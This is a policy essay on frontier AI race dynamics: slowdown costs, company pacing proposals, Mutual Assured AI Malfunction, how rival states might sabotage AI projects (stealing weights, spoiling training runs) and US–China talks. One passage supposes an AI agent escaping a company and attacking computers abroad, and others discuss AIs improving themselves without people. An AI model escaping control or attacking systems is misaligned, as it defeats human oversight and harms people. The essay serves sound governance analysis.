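Slowing down uses up less of a lead than stopping does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a period in which AI goes from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of its compute in capability research, a company gets through this period in 18 months. If it halves that share, it needs 22 months. The delay is only four months because the company's supply of compute doubles every six months, so it reaches the later stages with more chips. That delay would still use up most of a five-month lead over China.

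### Competitors at home

An American company has to worry about its domestic rivals before it worries about China. Amodei wrote that frontier companies in the United States are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). At times only weeks separate them. In the race model, a competitor one month behind would force the leader to drop almost all its precautions, however far behind China was.

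Lower enmity between American companies could reduce this pressure. OpenAI would presumably rather see Anthropic succeed than see a disaster. If enmity (*e*) were 0.2 between American companies and 1 between the United States and China, a domestic competitor one month behind would put the same pressure on the leader as a Chinese competitor five months behind. But enmity between companies may not be that low when their revenue depends on having the best model.

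Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the position of AI labs to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, though all would do better if nobody did. Gan estimates that three American companies in the 18-month race face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. One company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its competitors would slow down only part of the way.

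Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the model's other values to reproduce them. The results therefore show how competition works but provide little evidence about the actual danger. They also show a problem with any purely American agreement. The common rule adds 51 months, and no estimate puts the United States that far ahead of China. Unless China slowed down too, it would overtake the United States long before the delay ended.

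### The pacing proposals

By late 2026 the companies were asking for limits on themselves. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). On 29 September five leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the chipmaker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

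OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, and that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase.

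Any limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as unsure about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they give competitors a clearer view of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A limit on perplexity would also cover gains from better methods, which a limit on compute would miss.

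Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that it does not measure. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its models better at coding and research without changing their perplexity.

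According to the race model, exchanging figures may also lead companies to take more risks if they have no agreement, because they would know exactly how close they are. With an agreement, they need the same figures to check that everyone is keeping to it.

Anthropic had made its own proposals on the same day as OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He asked for laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and a slower pace at the frontier. On its own, Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. After training a model that advances the frontier,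 it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

Six weeks is a fifth to a quarter of the measured lead over China, and could be the whole lead over another American company. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pre-training some models and would have switched the chips to post-training anyway.

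The 14-day wait is a much smaller step. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls it hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separated today's AI from a dangerous level, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Häggström wants companies to stop, and compares Amodei's plan to driving slightly more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

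Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low, but agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for delays of weeks. Delays of many months would need a longer lead or China's cooperation, and Amodei is seeking both. Amodei (2026), in his earlier September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that Washington keep its export controls while working with Beijing on AI safety. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than an agreement on the speed of AI development.

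## How rivals might respond to falling behind

A state falling behind in AI can try to slow the leader down, pool resources with other states, or negotiate. Its choice depends on how much weaker it expects to become and on whether it believes the leader's promises.

### Why a weakening state might act early

War destroys things that both sides want, so both should prefer a deal that gives each what it could expect to win by fighting. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that they may still fight, mainly because each side hides its real strength and neither can be sure that the other will keep its promises.

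Powell (2006) put the problem of promises into a formula. Two states bargain over a territory, and one of them expects its chance of winning a war to fall by Δ. A war would destroy a share *d* of the territory's value. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it fights now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

A state that is falling behind has reason to start a war only if it gains more by fighting now instead of later than the war destroys. If a war would destroy 20% of the value at stake, the shift in power has to exceed 25 percentage points. Between two equally strong states, the shift can't exceed 50 points, so a war that destroys more than a third of the value is never worth starting. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that. The shift also has to be fast, because a rising state can offset a slow shift with a series of small concessions.

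A state loses less by attempting sabotage than by going to war, but sabotage may fail. Suppose a state's present power and security are worth 100 points. It has a reason to act if the loss it expects from waiting, multiplied by the chance that acting prevents that loss, is larger than what it would lose by acting. The numbers below are invented.

| Action and expected gap | Expected loss from waiting | Chance of success | Cost, including retaliation | Loss prevented | Worth acting? |
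|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, small gap | 5 | 30% | 3 | 1.5 | No |
| Hacking, large gap | 50 | 30% | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| Missile strike, large gap | 50 | 60% | 40 | 30 | No |
| Missile strike, certain domination | 90 | 60% | 40 | 54 | Yes |
| Missile strike, one-in-four chance of domination | 22.5 | 60% | 40 | 13.5 | No |

Hacking becomes worthwhile long before a missile strike does. A strike makes sense only for a state that is fairly sure the leader is about to dominate it, and sure that domination would be nearly as bad as losing everything. The case for a strike is weaker if it would only delay the leader, because it would prevent less harm.

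The leader could promise never to use its advantage to destroy a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why the rival may not believe this promise. A government that planned to dominate others would make the same promise, then break it once nobody could punish it for doing so. Even an honest government might change its mind once it had that much power, or be replaced by one with other aims.

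Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* to doubt that AI would lead to preventive war. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, citing Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

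### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing this danger comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it produce an AI that could dominate that power or escape everyone's control. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

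The sabotage could escalate in five steps:

1. Spies read a developer's internal messages and get into its staff's phones.
2. Saboteurs secretly steal weights, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy those buildings.
5. The attacker strikes many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

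Secret sabotage may go unnoticed because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) works through retaliation after an attack, while mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, so AI projects must stay vulnerable. A developer could bury its data centre, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They want states to agree not to build such protection, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

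Each side would also need to know what the other would attack and how far it would escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, keeping large stocks of chips away from reckless states, and letting inspectors distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

### Would the threat work?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a large number of AIs designing their successors without people would be a usable red line. They add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival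 has tested that threat.

A rival may still be unable to say when Anthropic crossed the red line if Claude's share of Anthropic's research work keeps rising towards 100%.

A rival also has to find out what is happening inside the data centre. Satellites show its size, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that the algorithms running there are much harder to identify from afar. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its central criticism of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would be just as dangerous in a race without MAIM. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks.

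Dispersed data centres make sabotage harder. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could rebuild or move its training run elsewhere.

By the compute formula used earlier, with G = 16, a leader that lost half its chips in an attack would fall back by only three months. To erase a seven-month lead, an attacker would have to destroy 80% of the leader's chips. Russia, about 20 months behind, would have to destroy 99% to catch up, and Iran or North Korea at least 99.9%. If the leader struck back and each side lost half its chips, the lag would stay the same because the ratio between their chip stocks would not change. Ruining one crucial training run would take much less force,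 but the leader would still have its older models, methods and staff.

The threat to attack a rival's AI programme may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China would have to risk nuclear war to stop something that might not threaten it. Other critics, led by the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman, observe that a state loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well keep going.

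Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even if it didn't stop the leader, because it would make the leader spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest methods, and would show how seriously its rivals took the danger. That is plausible, but much weaker than the original claim. A leader that expects to lose some training runs to hackers has a reason to improve its security, and may also have a reason to hurry.

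### What China could do

China has the most options but, for now, little reason to use the violent ones. In 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had hidden inside the networks of American energy, water and transport companies, apparently so it could disrupt them in a crisis. The group could probably also interfere with the power supply of some data centres. But China is only months behind, and copying American models brings it closer to the frontier without a confrontation.

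China's strongest lever may be Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race makes a crisis there more likely to turn into war. If a blockade stopped all growth in American computing capacity for a year while software kept improving, the formula implies a delay of about five months. That is a modest gain for a blockade that could start a war with the United States and would also cut off the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies still buy, rent and smuggle.

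China can follow American progress better than the other three. Its companies have used Claude on a huge scale, and many researchers in American laboratories studied in China. China would still learn about unreleased models late unless it had well-placed spies.

### What Russia could do

Russia has more than 4,000 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile and a record of reckless hacking. In 2017 its NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with weak AI might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models.

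Russia has a safer option, because it doesn't have to match American AI if its warheads can survive an attack. Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even AGI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear state. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile to get around American missile defences.

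Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as "Dead Hand", that could help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. If Russian leaders wrongly believed that an American AI had found all their submarines, they might act on that belief.

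### What Iran and North Korea could do

Iran can cause damage but can't stop frontier AI development. In 2012 a virus that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Iranian missiles can also reach Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners have planned a one-gigawatt data centre. But most American computing power is out of Iran's reach, and Iran has no nuclear weapons to discourage retaliation. A nuclear weapon would protect its government from a technologically superior enemy better than any AI model it could train, so a growing AI gap may strengthen the argument in Tehran for building a bomb.

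North Korea has nuclear warheads and few computer networks that an enemy could attack in return. It also has an unusual route into AI companies, where its programmers already seek remote jobs. One of them might report on a project or sabotage it by tampering with training data or weights, a method that Hendrycks and colleagues list. But few probably work near a frontier training run, and exposure would endanger a scheme that brings in money. A threat to use nuclear weapons over a training run would be hard to believe unless Pyongyang thought the regime's survival was at stake.

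All three can see large data centres in commercial satellite images and test any public model. They are unlikely to know much about unreleased models, so they would probably learn of a sudden jump in capability from its effects or from China.

### What the four have shared

| Resource | What has moved between them | No public sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Western components reach Russia through China, and traders smuggle graphics cards into North Korea | Large Chinese deliveries of frontier AI chips |
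| Models | All three weaker states can download Chinese open models | Joint training runs, or shared access to China's unreleased models |
| Money | Russia pays North Korea for arms, and Chinese brokers have laundered stolen cryptocurrency for North Korea | A common fund for AI |
| Skills | Iran gave Russia its Shahed drone, and North Korean drone crews have gone to Russia | Chinese experts leading large training runs in the other states |

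Partnerships among the rival states are mostly deals between two of them. The closest is between Russia and North Korea, whose 2024 treaty commits them to mutual defence and lists AI among the fields for joint research. That year, Russia also vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Neither country has many chips to give the other. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, neither Russia nor China came to its defence.

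Pooling chips with Russia and North Korea would do almost nothing for China's position at the frontier. The formula implies that China's lag would shrink by about a day if it got all the GPUs that the Russian bank Sber reportedly gathered. Russia could offer battlefield data and North Korea stolen code, which might help China more than their chips would.

China also has reasons not to share much AI technology with Russia or North Korea, beyond its own shortage of chips. If it openly supplied Russia with AI chips, it could lose the licences under which the United States still allows some Nvidia sales. North Korea could use a very capable model to attack Chinese banks.

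Some of these reasons depend on American policy. If Washington withdrew the remaining licences and cut off Chinese companies completely, Beijing would have less to lose by helping the others. It might then give Russia or Iran access to its best models to keep the United States busy elsewhere. Renting out access would suit China better than handing over the weights, because it could end the access at any time.

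### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI while competing over it. They agreed to new talks at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The first round took place in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails for AI (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Under one proposal, each side would notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

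Xi Jinping then visited Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The two governments did agree to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reported that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

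Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China AI dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep people in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A working channel could prevent a misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent escaped from a company and attacked computers in the other country, but it would not limit what either side builds.

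### Promises, shared benefits and verification

In a larger bargain, the leader would share the benefits of advanced AI in return for limits on its rivals. Promises of later benefits face the problem in Powell's model, because the leader will be stronger by then and could break them. Delivering chips or medicines now is more convincing, though chips also reduce the lead.

The rival may not need complete reassurance to hold back from a strike. Patell and Guest point out that it will probably be unsure whether AI can bring dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether the United States would use that power to destroy others. In the missile example, which assumes that domination is certain, a strike stops being worthwhile if the rival instead puts the chance of domination below 74%. Patell and Guest suggest several ways to lower the rival's estimate, including public commitments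 and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. The rival would need some way to check that the model the military uses in secret follows the same rules.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Suppose a state gets 10 points for winning a race, 6 if both states hold back, and 0 if it loses or the race ends in disaster. Suppose also that any race has an even chance of ending in disaster. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 5 points on average, so holding back is better. If the rival races, holding back is worth 0 and racing is worth 2.5, assuming both states are equally likely to win. The states will therefore hold back if they trust each other to do the same, and race otherwise.

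An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects rival governments to race. It calls the present situation a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's victory more. That fear is justified only while neither can check what the other is doing, so verification is central to easing it.

Verification is difficult because civilians and soldiers use the same chips and models. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that inspectors would need extensive access to each side's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through special hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI inspect a data centre and report only whether the data centre complies.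 Both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, and it could not find undeclared data centres.

### Does a narrow gap make agreement easier?

When the gap is narrow, neither side can expect to dominate soon, and both have something to give up in negotiations. Nuclear history offers some support for this. Talks failed during the American monopoly on the bomb, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay defending MAIM also accepts that states would have less reason to sabotage each other if the gap were sure to stay small.

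A wide lead also lets the leader slow down safely and gives it more time to discover cheating. Inspectors would have to find a secret training project within five months if the lead were that short, before the cheater caught up, while an inspection every six months might be enough with a two-year lead.

When a rival falls behind, a deal becomes harder to reach because the leader has less need of one and the follower has more reason to fear being frozen in second place. If automated research sped up progress, the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in capability, and a gap that had seemed tolerable could become frightening before negotiators had finished.

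Because the gap with China is currently narrow, both sides have reasons to talk, but neither could rely on slow inspections. An agreement to limit frontier training would therefore need continuous monitoring of large data centres from the start. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no frontier training to limit, so a deal with them would have to cover what they do with other people's models, such as hacking hospitals or putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons. Their lag would not make such a deal easier to verify, because the software can run on a few servers.
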